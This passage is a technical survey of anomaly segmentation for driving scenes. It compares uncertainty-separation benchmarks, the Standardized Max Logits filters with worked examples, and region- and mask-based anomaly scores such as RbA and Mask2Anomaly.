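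But the network's FPR95 was 47.4%, so some anomalous pixels still scored lower than almost half of the normal ones. Training was also often unstable, and Blum and colleagues had to reduce the weight of the two Dirichlet terms in the loss to a tenth.

### ValUES

Testing whether two measures are separate requires data in which both the ambiguity and the novelty are known. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, built three such tests:

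- **Toy shapes.** They blurred the borders of spheres in 3D images and simulated three annotators who drew the borders differently. For novelty, they changed the colour, shape or position of the objects.
- **Lung scans.** Four annotators had outlined each nodule, so their disagreement measured ambiguity. For novelty, the test data contained nodules with a different texture, or malignant nodules when the training data had only benign ones.
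- **Street scenes.** They randomly switched the labels of five classes, including road and car, to a second version of the class with a probability of one third. Training used images from the game GTA V, and real Cityscapes images served as the novel data.

They then checked whether each uncertainty map matched the known ambiguity and whether its total or peak uncertainty distinguished novel images from familiar ones. For dropout and ensembles, they used expected entropy as the aleatoric measure and mutual information as the epistemic measure.

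| | Toy shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric measures match ambiguity | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Epistemic measures match ambiguity | No | Often | No |
| Epistemic measures detect novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aleatoric measures detect novelty | Depends on the data | Partially | Mostly not |

Ideally, the answers in each column would be yes, no, yes and no. The street scenes come much closer to this than the lung scans. Kahl and colleagues note that the ambiguity in the lung scans lies mostly at the borders of the nodules, whereas the switched labels in the street scenes cover whole regions. The epistemic measures therefore often responded to ambiguity at real borders, which would be expected if sampled models place the same border in slightly different positions. Even in the street scenes, most aleatoric measures overemphasized borders relative to the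 regions with switched labels.

The novelty test used whole images, so it doesn't show whether these measures can find one unknown object in a familiar street. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) also criticize the random label switching as unrealistic, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce the ambiguity perfectly.

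Christensen and colleagues trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three medical datasets. In every combination with an explicit epistemic method, the average epistemic uncertainty was less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty, and multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help. Ensembles were best at separating the two kinds of uncertainty, perhaps because their members are trained independently.

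Borders also affected how well detectors sorted whole images into familiar and novel. Larger objects have longer borders and often more total uncertainty, so a detector may flag images just because they contain large objects. On the lung scans, Christensen and colleagues got the best results by dividing the uncertainty by the length of the predicted border. They did not test energy or feature density.

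### Wider tests of separation

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods for classifying whole images. For all 12 of the methods that predict a range of class probabilities, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

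The results give some support to using two separate measurements. Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and its correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. It was also the best at detecting unfamiliar images, which in this test were familiar photographs corrupted with noise, blur or other effects. However, it was the only method tuned on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were slightly stronger. DDU, which uses a similar density without this tuning, was the worst detector, with an AUROC of 0.675.

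If most distant objects in a dataset are both blurry and rare, even perfect measures of ambiguity and novelty will be correlated, so a high correlation does not prove that the measures have failed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter test by de Jong and colleagues, in which each estimate must track its own kind of uncertainty and stay the same when only the other kind changes. Pretraining can make separation much worse by this standard. The paper reports a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained network, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

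Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found that most methods measure how much plausible models vary but miss the bias in their predictions. An ensemble shows the same weakness when every member confidently labels a crate "road". Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest to the true uncertainty.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. One part estimates epistemic uncertainty by learning to predict reducible errors, and the other estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning from persistent ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. But the network can learn only from errors on the data it has,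 so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty may not be high for an object unlike anything in that data.

### Do the two categories apply to unknown objects?

A single softmax network outputs one set of class probabilities, with no measure of how uncertain those probabilities are. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) therefore treats all of the network's uncertainty as aleatoric. This is odd for an object outside the training classes, such as a dog on the road. If the network gives "person" and "pole" equal probabilities, that does not mean the dog is actually ambiguous between those two classes.

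Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues avoid the problem by checking for novelty first. They report aleatoric uncertainty only for points that pass this check, because they consider the estimate unreliable for anything unlike the training data. Malinin and Gales go further, holding that neither category is meaningful for such inputs.

One argument for keeping the aleatoric category is that a pixel covering half a dog and half asphalt is a mixture whether or not the network has seen a dog. No set of probabilities over the 19 classes is correct for that pixel, because none of the classes fits the dog. If there were a "dog" class, the ambiguity at the dog's outline would be well defined. The stricter position therefore seems right about the network's estimate, but that does not mean the image itself contains no ambiguity.

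*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) calls uncertainty epistemic if one can foresee reducing it with more or better information, so whether uncertainty about a distant object counts as epistemic depends on whether a sharper camera is an option. Even with a fixed camera, some of the uncertainty may come from the network, since Nekrasov and colleagues improved recognition of small objects just by enlarging the image.

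*It's all in your head* (2026) follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti in arguing that all uncertainty is personal, and that epistemic probability can describe chance as well as ignorance, so randomness doesn't need a separate kind of probability. On this view, "aleatoric" may still be a useful label for uncertainty that a given camera and dataset cannot resolve, but that uncertainty isn't a property of the distant object.

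A moving car also gets more information without a new camera or more training. At 50 km/h, it travels about 14 metres in a second, which makes a stationary object 50 metres ahead look almost 40% wider. Uncertainty that is irreducible in one frame may therefore disappear a few frames later. Anomaly benchmarks define anomalies by class, so flagging a distant car is a false alarm whether the uncertainty about it is aleatoric or epistemic.

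## Correcting the score map after prediction

A filter applied after prediction can suppress many false alarms without retraining the network. The predicted labels already show where one class changes to another, and isolated specks stand out from their surroundings, so the filter can work without identifying the cause of the uncertainty. Standardized Max Logits (SML), Jung and colleagues' method for correcting the different logit ranges of the classes, applies two such filters after the standardisation.

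### Standardising by predicted class

The first step runs the network over the training images once. For each class c, it computes the mean μ꜀ and standard deviation σ꜀ of the max logit over all pixels that the network predicts as c. A new pixel with max logit L and predicted class c then gets the standardised value

S = (L − μ꜀) / σ꜀

A low S suggests an anomaly, so the anomaly score is −S.

Suppose road pixels have a mean max logit of 12 with a standard deviation of 2, and train pixels have a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An unknown object that the network labels "road" has a max logit of 7. Max logit ranks an ordinary train pixel, at 6, as more anomalous than the object. After standardisation, the train pixel has a score of 0 and the object has a score of −2.5, so the object correctly ranks as more anomalous. But if the network labels the object "train" with a max logit of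 6, its standardised score is 0, the same as that of an average train pixel.

### Replacing scores near borders

The second step, iterative boundary suppression, marks a band around every change of predicted class. It replaces each score in the band with the average of the scores in the surrounding 3 × 3 window, counting only pixels outside the band:

new S at pixel b = Σ Sₚ Mₚ / Σ Mₚ

The sums run over the pixels p in the window, and Mₚ is 0 inside the band and 1 outside it. If a pixel is so deep in the band that its window contains no pixels outside the band, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The calculation below assumes that such a pixel keeps its current score for that pass. The method makes four passes, with band widths of 8, 6, 4 and 2 pixels, so that corrected scores move inwards from the edges of the band.

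These widths cover both sides of the border. *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* explains that the band loses one pixel from each side after every pass, leaving widths of 4, 3, 2 and then 1 pixels per side. Read literally, the formula in the main paper gives 8, 6, 4 and 2 pixels per side. The band would then lose two pixels per side after each pass, but the window reaches only one pixel, so every second pixel would keep its old score. These would include the two pixels right at the border, where scores tend to be highest.

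The table shows the four passes on one row of pixels that crosses from road (pixels 1 to 6) to car (pixels 7 to 12). The anomaly scores are invented, and the rows above and below are identical to it.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Width 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
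| Width 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Width 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Width 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the first pass, only pixels 3 and 10 have a neighbour outside the band, and each takes that neighbour's score. Each later pass does the same for the pixels one step further in. At the end, the road side of the band has the score of pixel 2 and the car side has the score of pixel 11, so the peak at the border is gone.

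The correction's effect on an unknown object three pixels wide depends on the object's predicted label. In the next table, the object covers pixels 6 to 8. In case A, the network labels it "pole" and everything else "road". In case B, the network labels the object "road", like the surface to its left, and the sidewalk begins at pixel 9.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
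|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Case A, end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Case B, end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In case A, the whole object is in the band for the first three passes but has no neighbours outside the band, so its scores stay the same. In the last pass, its middle pixel leaves the band and its score spreads to the other two, which makes the object stand out more clearly. In case B, normal road scores spread over the object and erase it. Border suppression is therefore most dangerous for a small obstacle that lies against a kerb and has the same label as the road.

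An object of two by two pixels disappears even if it has its own label. The band's width is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, so in the last pass the road pixels diagonally beyond the object's corners are already outside the band. The 3 × 3 window includes those pixels and copies their scores onto the object.

### Smoothing with gaps

The third step, dilated smoothing, targets isolated high or low scores away from borders. It replaces every score with a weighted average of 49 scores in a 7 × 7 grid. The weights come from a Gaussian:

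K = exp(−(Δi² + Δj²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here Δi and Δj count grid steps from the centre, and σ is 1. The filter is dilated, with neighbouring grid points six pixels apart, so it covers an area 37 pixels wide while using only 49 values.

The centre of the grid has a weight of about 0.16. When the grid is centred on a pixel of an object at most six pixels wide and tall, every other grid point falls outside the object, so 84% of the weight goes to its surroundings. If such an object has a score of 3.5 and the road around it has a score of 0.1, the object's score drops to about 0.64. At its centre, a square object 13 pixels wide keeps 78% of its score difference from the road, and one 25 pixels wide keeps 98%.

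The filter shrinks a speck of rough asphalt by the same amount as a small obstacle of the same size and score. No setting avoids this, because the filter uses only the scores and their positions. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as noise. awesome-davian's *Standardized Max Logits [Eng]*, a summary by the method's first author, repeats the warning.

Medical imaging has the same problem. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), a method for finding brain lesions in newborns, averages its anomaly map over 5 × 5 neighbourhoods to remove isolated responses. According to the paper, too large a neighbourhood dilutes small lesions and spreads high scores into healthy tissue.

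### How much each step contributes

Jung and colleagues measured the steps separately on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. All values are percentages.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 18.77 | 38.13 |
| Standardised max logit | 27.61 | 15.46 |
| Standardised, with border suppression | 31.63 | 14.58 |
| Standardised, with smoothing | 36.00 | 15.65 |
| Standardised, with both | 36.55 | 14.53 |

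Standardisation accounts for 22.7 points of the 23.6-point fall in FPR95. The two filters together add about as much AP as standardisation does, but lower FPR95 by less than one more point. Most of their AP gain comes from smoothing. Adding border suppression to smoothing raises AP by only 0.55 points but lowers FPR95 by 1.1 points.

Suppressing borders removes about 6% of the false positives that remain after standardisation, or roughly 15,000 pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image. The actual number of border errors may differ, because the threshold also moves and the filter may leave some border pixels flagged. But if most of the false positives were at borders, the drop would probably be much larger. This fits the earlier estimate that border pixels have some of the highest scores but account for few of the false positives at 95% recall.

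Even with all three steps, only about one in 55 flagged pixels is anomalous at 95% recall, compared with about one in 140 with max logit alone.

Changing the filter settings can also improve one metric while worsening the other. *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* reports that a fifth border pass, starting from a band ten pixels wide, lowered FPR95 from 14.53% to 14.22% but also lowered AP from 36.55% to 36.44%. For smoothing, AP was highest with grid points six pixels apart, while FPR95 was lowest with three. The researchers chose the settings with the highest AP on the images they also used for the ablation, so results on those images are probably slightly optimistic. On the hidden test images, the full method had an AP of 31.05% and an FPR95 of 21.52%.

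### Why standardisation has to come first

The same two filters help little on scores that have not been standardised. On MSP, they raised AP by 1.08 points but also raised FPR95 by 3.24. On max logit, they lowered AP by 1.45 points and raised FPR95 by 2.60.

Jung and colleagues point out that the same max logit means different things in different classes, so averaging across classes is misleading. It can raise the false positive rate, as in the earlier example, where road with a max logit of 12 meets a train with a max logit of 6. About 30% of the smoothing weight of a road pixel at the border falls on the train, so the pixel's max logit drops to 10.2. A small unknown object with a max logit of 7 in the middle of the road rises to 11.2, because its surroundings are all at 12. Before smoothing, the object ranked as more anomalous than any of this road, but now it ranks as more normal than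 the road beside the train.

With standardised scores, the road and the train are both at 0, and smoothing leaves them unchanged. Smoothing still moves the object's score closer to theirs, from −2.5 to about −0.4, but the object remains the most anomalous of the three.

For MSP, Jung and colleagues blame overconfidence, which gives unknown and known objects similar scores before any filtering. Border suppression could make this worse. If the network confidently labels a crate "car", the MSP may be low only along the crate's outline, where the network gives both "car" and "road" substantial probability. The filter replaces those low scores with confident ones from the interior, which removes the only sign of the crate. The threshold for 95% recall must then drop further. Jung and colleagues did not test this explanation.

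The order of the two filters matters for a similar reason. Smoothing alone raised the FPR95 of the standardised scores from 15.46% to 15.65%, probably because it spread high border scores into the normal regions beside them. Smoothing gives a pixel six pixels away from a long, straight border about a quarter of the border's score. Border suppression cannot correct that pixel afterwards because it covers only four pixels on each side of the border. Applying border suppression first removes the high border scores before smoothing can spread them.

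### The cost for known classes

False alarms also damage the ordinary segmentation, because a pixel flagged as unknown loses its class label. Jung and colleagues took the threshold that finds 95% of anomalous pixels on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, applied it to the Cityscapes validation images, and counted each flagged pixel as lost from its class.

| Score | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No anomaly detection | 80.33 |
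| MSP | 19.22 |
| Max logit | 26.19 |
| Full SML method | 68.65 |

With MSP, a car set to detect nearly every obstacle pixel would have almost no usable segmentation left. The full method still loses a lot, about 12 points.

The losses in mIoU also suggest that MSP and max logit flag a much larger share of some classes than of others. If a detector flagged the same share of every class, mIoU would fall by roughly that share. For the full method, whose FPR95 is 14.53%, this gives an mIoU of 68.7, almost exactly the measured value. For MSP and max logit, it gives about 44 and 50, far above the measured 19 and 26. The classes they flag most may be small or rare ones, which count as much as road in mIoU. This check is rough because the false positive rates come from a different dataset.

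The corrections add about 15 milliseconds to the running time for each full-size image. On one graphics card, the segmentation network took 60.5 milliseconds, standardisation 0.9, border suppression 13.3 and smoothing 0.4, for a total of 75.0. SynthCP, which detects anomalies by rebuilding the image from its predicted labels, took 146.9 milliseconds.

### Other networks and unfamiliar roads

SML improves on max logit for every network Jung and colleagues tried, but the results vary widely. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. The first four networks use the DeepLabv3+ architecture with different backbones.

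| Network | mIoU | Max logit | Full SML method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 80.3 | 18.8 / 38.1 | 36.6 / 14.5 |
| ResNeSt | 79.1 | 22.6 / 51.1 | 31.4 / 30.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 9.0 / 49.0 | 18.5 / 19.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.7 | 7.2 / 36.2 | 17.0 / 16.6 |
| EfficientPS | 79.3 | 3.8 / 48.8 | 5.9 / 21.9 |

EfficientPS segments known classes about as well as the ResNeSt network, but its AP is less than a fifth as high. Standardisation can align the ranges of the classes, but it cannot separate known from unknown objects if their logits do not already differ.

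SML also does poorly on small obstacles on unfamiliar roads. *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (Zeng and Tomite, 2024) reports an AP of 3.4% and an FPR95 of 36.8% for SML on RoadObstacle21, both much worse than the 15.7% and 16.6% that Chan and colleagues reported for plain MSP. On RoadAnomaly21, which has larger objects, SML does better than MSP, with an AP of 46.8% and an FPR95 of 39.5%.

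Smoothing may have erased some small obstacles, but standardisation could also be a cause. Its means and standard deviations come from Cityscapes, which has no snow-covered roads. In the earlier example, a snowy road with a max logit of 8 would have an S of −2, close to the unknown object's −2.5. The comparison reports only the full method, so it does not separate the two causes.

### Averaging over similar features

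Zeng and Tomite average over pixels with similar features, wherever they lie in the image. A thin obstacle could then borrow from its own pixels instead of from the road around it, and a patch of gravel could borrow from the rest of the gravel. Their method, RWPM, changes the features before the network computes its logits:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the features of every pair of pixels. It is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction.
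2. Turn each pixel's similarities into weights that add up to one, using wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(similarityᵢⱼ / τ) with τ = 0.01. A pixel gives itself no weight.
3. Replace each pixel's features with a mixture of this weighted average and its original features, and repeat several times.
4. Compute the logits and the anomaly score from the new features as usual.

If fᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the feature vector of pixel i after t rounds, step 3 is

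fᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = α Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ + (1 − α) fᵢ⁽⁰⁾

RWPM uses a random walk that, at each step, moves to a similar pixel with probability α or otherwise returns to its starting pixel. With τ = 0.01, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.99 gets about 8,100 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.90. RWPM needs this sharp preference to work well. On RoadAnomaly, it raised the AP of the RbA detector from 85.4% to 87.3%, but with τ = 1, which spreads the weights over nearly all pixels, AP fell to 21.6%.

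Zeng and Tomite added RWPM to four detectors already trained on outlier images. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent before and after.

| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, before | After | RoadObstacle21, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 58.8 / 4.8 | 66.9 / 3.7 | 5.0 / 12.7 | 14.5 / 11.2 |
| Balanced Energy | 67.1 / 2.9 | 73.0 / 2.4 | 9.1 / 18.8 | 20.0 / 16.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 65.3 / 7.8 | 65.4 / 7.3 | 93.1 / 0.20 | 93.8 / 0.18 |
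| RbA | 70.8 / 6.3 | 71.2 / 6.1 | 91.9 / 0.46 | 93.3 / 0.28 |

The gains extend to small obstacles, where smoothing by position is riskiest. RbA's component-wise F1 score on RoadObstacle21 rose from 60.9% to 69.9%. However, the researchers used different values of α for different detectors and datasets. For Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, they set it to 0.1, which leaves the features nearly unchanged. When they applied RWPM to Mask2Former, a segmentation network without outlier training, they reported only its accuracy on known classes, where mIoU rose from 82.25% to 82.43%, so it is unclear how much RWPM would help plain max logit or energy find unknown objects.

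Borders remain difficult for this method too. In an image of a boar on a gravel road, the walk separated most road pixels from the boar's pixels but moved some road pixels close to them. Zeng and Tomite attribute this to those road pixels' position at the animal's outline. The most similar neighbours of a pixel with mixed features may be on the wrong side of the border. The method can also fail when the network's features are poor, since the walk would move an obstacle whose features resemble the road's closer to the road and make it look even more normal.

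Comparing every pair of pixels takes a lot of computation, because a feature map of 512 by 1024 pixels requires a matrix with more than 524,000 rows and as many columns. Zeng and Tomite therefore split the map into tiles and run the walk within each one. With four tiles and 20 rounds, RbA's speed on RoadAnomaly still fell from 11.1 to 2.0 frames per second. With 64 tiles, it ran at 6.3 frames per second and kept most of the gain, with an AP of 86.9%.

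### Filters from recent detectors

Newer filters use the image to determine which pixels to average. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels of about 200 pixels each and averages the energy within each one. Since superpixels tend to follow visible edges, they should mix an object with the road less often than a fixed grid does.

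Superpixel averaging does little for small obstacles. On the validation images of RoadObstacle21, averaging alone lowered AP from 34.5% to 33.4%. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it raised AP slightly, from 16.1% to 16.6%, but also raised FPR95 from 41.8% to 45.2%. It helped most on Fishyscapes Static, where AP rose from 41.7% to 53.7%. Udayangani and colleagues combine the averaged energy with a measure of the geometry of the features, and adding this measure raised AP on the small obstacles to 69.0%.

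*FlowCLAS* (2024) smooths scores within masks from a separate segmentation model. For each mask, it sorts the pixel scores into 20 bins, finds the most common bin and replaces every score outside that bin with the bin's mean. As long as interior pixels fill the most common bin, an uncertain rim does not affect the object's score, whereas it would shift an ordinary average. The filter increased AP from 86.1% to 88.8% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and from 92.0% to 93.0% on RoadAnomaly, and changed FPR95 by less than one point on each.

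A method can also replace the fixed threshold instead of the scores. *OoDDINO* applies one threshold inside regions where an object detector finds a possible anomaly and another outside them. This avoids diluting small objects, but an obstacle the detector misses must pass the background threshold.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) first averages the anomaly scores over segments. It then uses SAM 3, a foundation model that segments whatever a text describes, to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives every pixel in those regions the lowest anomaly score in the image. For PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, averaging alone raised FPR95 from 8.9% to 13.0%, and suppressing the recognised regions then lowered it to 5.2%. AP rose from 40.6% to 73.1% over the two steps.

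The same suppression raised the FPR95 of the paper's own detector on this dataset from 6.7% to 11.0%, although AP improved from 77.2% to 81.3%. Suppression can only lower scores, so FPR95 could rise only if some of the lowered pixels belonged to real anomalies. SAM 3 must therefore have marked parts of some obstacles as familiar. The complete system takes 7.7 seconds per image, and the segmentation steps account for three quarters of that.

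## Scoring whole regions instead of single pixels

An uncertain border is usually a small part of the car or road it belongs to. If a method gives the whole region one score, the confident pixels inside can outweigh the uncertain ones along the edge.

Suppose each pixel in a known car has an anomaly score of 0.05, except in a rim three pixels wide just inside the car's outline, where each pixel scores 0.8. Every pixel in an unknown object scores 0.4. Any pixel-wise threshold low enough to flag the object also flags the rim of every car. The table gives the mean score of each region when the regions are square.

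| Region | Share of pixels in the rim | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Known car, 100 pixels wide | 12% | 0.14 |
| Known car, 40 pixels wide | 28% | 0.26 |
| Known car, 20 pixels wide | 51% | 0.43 |
| Unknown object, any size | No separate rim | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.3 on the mean separates the object from the two larger cars, but the smallest car still scores higher than the object. This happens for any car less than about 22 pixels wide, so averaging helps least with distant objects.

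Averaging also requires regions that contain both the rim and the interior. If a method forms regions by grouping high-scoring pixels, the rim becomes its own region with a mean of 0.8. Even when a region covers the whole object, if the network confidently labels a crate "car" and is uncertain only along the crate's outline, the crate has the same mean as a real car of that size.

### Accepting or rejecting each candidate

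Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, form regions by grouping high-scoring pixels, so they need another way to recognise a border. They use a second classifier, in a step they call meta-classification:

1. Divide the softmax entropy by log 19, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and flag every pixel at or above a threshold t.
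2. Treat each connected group of flagged pixels as a candidate object.
3. Describe each candidate by its size, its ratio of interior to boundary pixels, and the averages and variances of several uncertainty measures.
4. Use logistic regression on these numbers to accept or reject the candidate.

A region's shape can show that it is a border even when its uncertainty does not. A 2 by 200 pixel strip and a 20 by 20 pixel square both contain 400 pixels, but the strip has no interior pixels, while 81% of the square's pixels are interior.

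The table shows the results on the *Lost and Found* test images for a network without outlier training. The published F1 scores imply about 1,660 annotated objects.

| Threshold t | False candidates, before | After | Missed objects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,584 | 386 | 77 | 314 |
| 0.3 | 7,349 | 412 | 218 | 302 |
| 0.5 | 809 | 94 | 662 | 686 |

At t = 0.3, the classifier removes 94% of the false candidates but loses 84 more objects. Raising the threshold to 0.5 instead would leave 809 false candidates and 662 missed objects, which is worse on both measures. Lowering it to 0.1 finds many more objects at first, but the classifier then rejects most of the additional ones.

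At t = 0.3, MSP alone could hardly distinguish real candidates from false ones (AUROC 0.53), whereas the meta-classifier reached 0.97. Chan and colleagues also tested a network retrained to have high entropy on outlier images. With that network, the meta-classifier reduced false candidates from 8,068 to 290 but increased missed objects from 191 to 308.

These counts are more lenient than the component metrics described earlier. A candidate counts as correct if it shares even one pixel with an annotated object, so flagging only the object's outline is enough. False alarms outside the road do not count. The results also do not show how many of the rejected candidates were borders.

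The classifier also needs annotated examples of real and false candidates. Chan and colleagues tested each candidate with a classifier trained on the other candidates from the same dataset, so the results do not show how well the classifier would work on unfamiliar roads.

### Networks that predict masks

Mask2Former, the segmentation network behind several recent detectors, predicts a set of masks and classifies each mask as a whole. Mask n has a membership value Mₙ between 0 and 1 at every pixel and one set of class probabilities Pₙ(k). The support for class k at a pixel is

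Lₖ = Σₙ Pₙ(k) Mₙ

Each pixel gets the class with the most support. A car's mask has the same class probabilities at its edge as in its middle, but a pixel's membership in the mask must still fall from about 1 to 0 across the car's outline.

Mask2Anomaly, the method from *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, computes a pixel's anomaly score from its best-supported class, as 1 − maxₖ Lₖ. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022), short for "rejected by all", instead applies tanh to the support for each known class and uses the negative of the sum, −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ). The table compares the two scores on invented pixels.

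| Pixel | Support | Mask2Anomaly score | RbA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road interior | Road 1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Border | Road 0.5, car 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.92 |
| Border with weak support | Road 0.2, car 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.39 |
| Unknown object labelled "road" | Road 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.54 |
| Unknown object outside all masks | Road 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Like MSP, Mask2Anomaly wrongly ranks the first border as more anomalous than the object labelled "road". RbA ranks them correctly. Because tanh flattens high values, RbA even scores this border as more normal than the road interior, as long as both masks have a membership of at least 0.40. If both memberships drop to 0.2, RbA also ranks the border as more anomalous than the object.

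The mask memberships at a pixel can add up to nearly zero where no mask fits. Summing ordinary softmax probabilities would not help, because they add up to one at every pixel.

Nayal and colleagues grouped pixels by their class support. As expected, interior pixels had strong support from one mask, border pixels had moderate support from two, and unknown objects had almost none. Ambiguous background regions had weak support from several masks, which also adds up to a fairly normal score. But an unknown object with weak support from several classes can be missed for the same reason. Four classes with a support of 0.2 each give an RbA score of −0.79, slightly more normal than the road interior in the table.

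Nayal and colleagues also ran max logit, which uses only the highest-scoring class, on Mask2Former. The table compares the AP and FPR95 (in percent) of max logit and RbA, both without outlier training.

| Score | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 77.3 / 16.9 | 58.5 / 22.1 |
| RbA | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |

Summing lowers FPR95 much more than it raises AP. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the reduction in FPR95 equals about 196,000 pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image. A ten-pixel-wide band along the borders would need to be almost ten times as long as the image is wide to contain them, so much of the improvement probably comes from ambiguous regions, not just borders.

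The results also depend heavily on the backbone. These figures use Swin-B, a transformer. With the convolutional ResNet-101, RbA had an FPR95 of 82.7% on RoadAnomaly before outlier training.

Mask2Anomaly removes many false alarms with a refinement step that sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts a background class other than road, such as vegetation or sky. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, this step reduced FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5%, while AP rose only from 69.0% to 69.4%. The same score on an unmodified Mask2Former without this step had an FPR95 of 89.4%, so predicting masks is not enough by itself to prevent false alarms.

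*Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* reports that Mask2Anomaly reduced the average FPR95 over five datasets by 60%, from 16.8% for the previous best method, DenseHybrid, to 6.7%. But the entire reduction comes from RoadAnomaly, where FPR95 fell from 64.0% to 13.5%. On the other four datasets, both methods average 5.0%.

Even the RoadAnomaly comparison is uncertain. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists DenseHybrid's AP on this dataset as 64.0% and its FPR95 as 43.2%. With that FPR95, the average reduction would be 47%. Both detectors also train with outlier objects, so neither estimate of the reduction isolates the effect of using masks.

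Yan and Elger's method looks for gaps in the road mask that Mask2Former predicts. It traces the road's outline, fills it in, and treats any part missing from the mask as a possible obstacle. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If none fits well enough, the whole gap gets a high anomaly score.

This should avoid false alarms along the outer edge of the road, because that edge does not enclose a gap. For the same reason, the gap search could miss an obstacle that touches the kerb, although a separate score map from the masks might still detect it. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, the method had an AP of 67.4% and an FPR95 of 11.2%. Adding text prompts for unexpected objects raised AP to 75.0% but did not change FPR95.

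### Segments from a general model

A network trained on 19 classes may not produce a separate mask for a crate. *UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) therefore gets the crate's outline from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which segments whatever lies at a given point without classifying it. UGainS picks 50 points from the high-scoring parts of an RbA map, spread as far apart as possible, and prompts SAM with each point to get a segment. It then averages the RbA scores within each segment and adds that average to the original pixel scores.

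Many of the points lie on the edges of uncertain regions, and only 35% land on an unknown object. This matters less than it would for a pixel-wise detector. If a point falls on an uncertain kerb and SAM returns the whole sidewalk, the average includes the interior, where uncertainty is low. However, Nekrasov and colleagues found that using more points also produced small segments along boundaries and more false positives. Increasing the number of points from 50 to 300 lowered AP from 80.1% to 78.6%.

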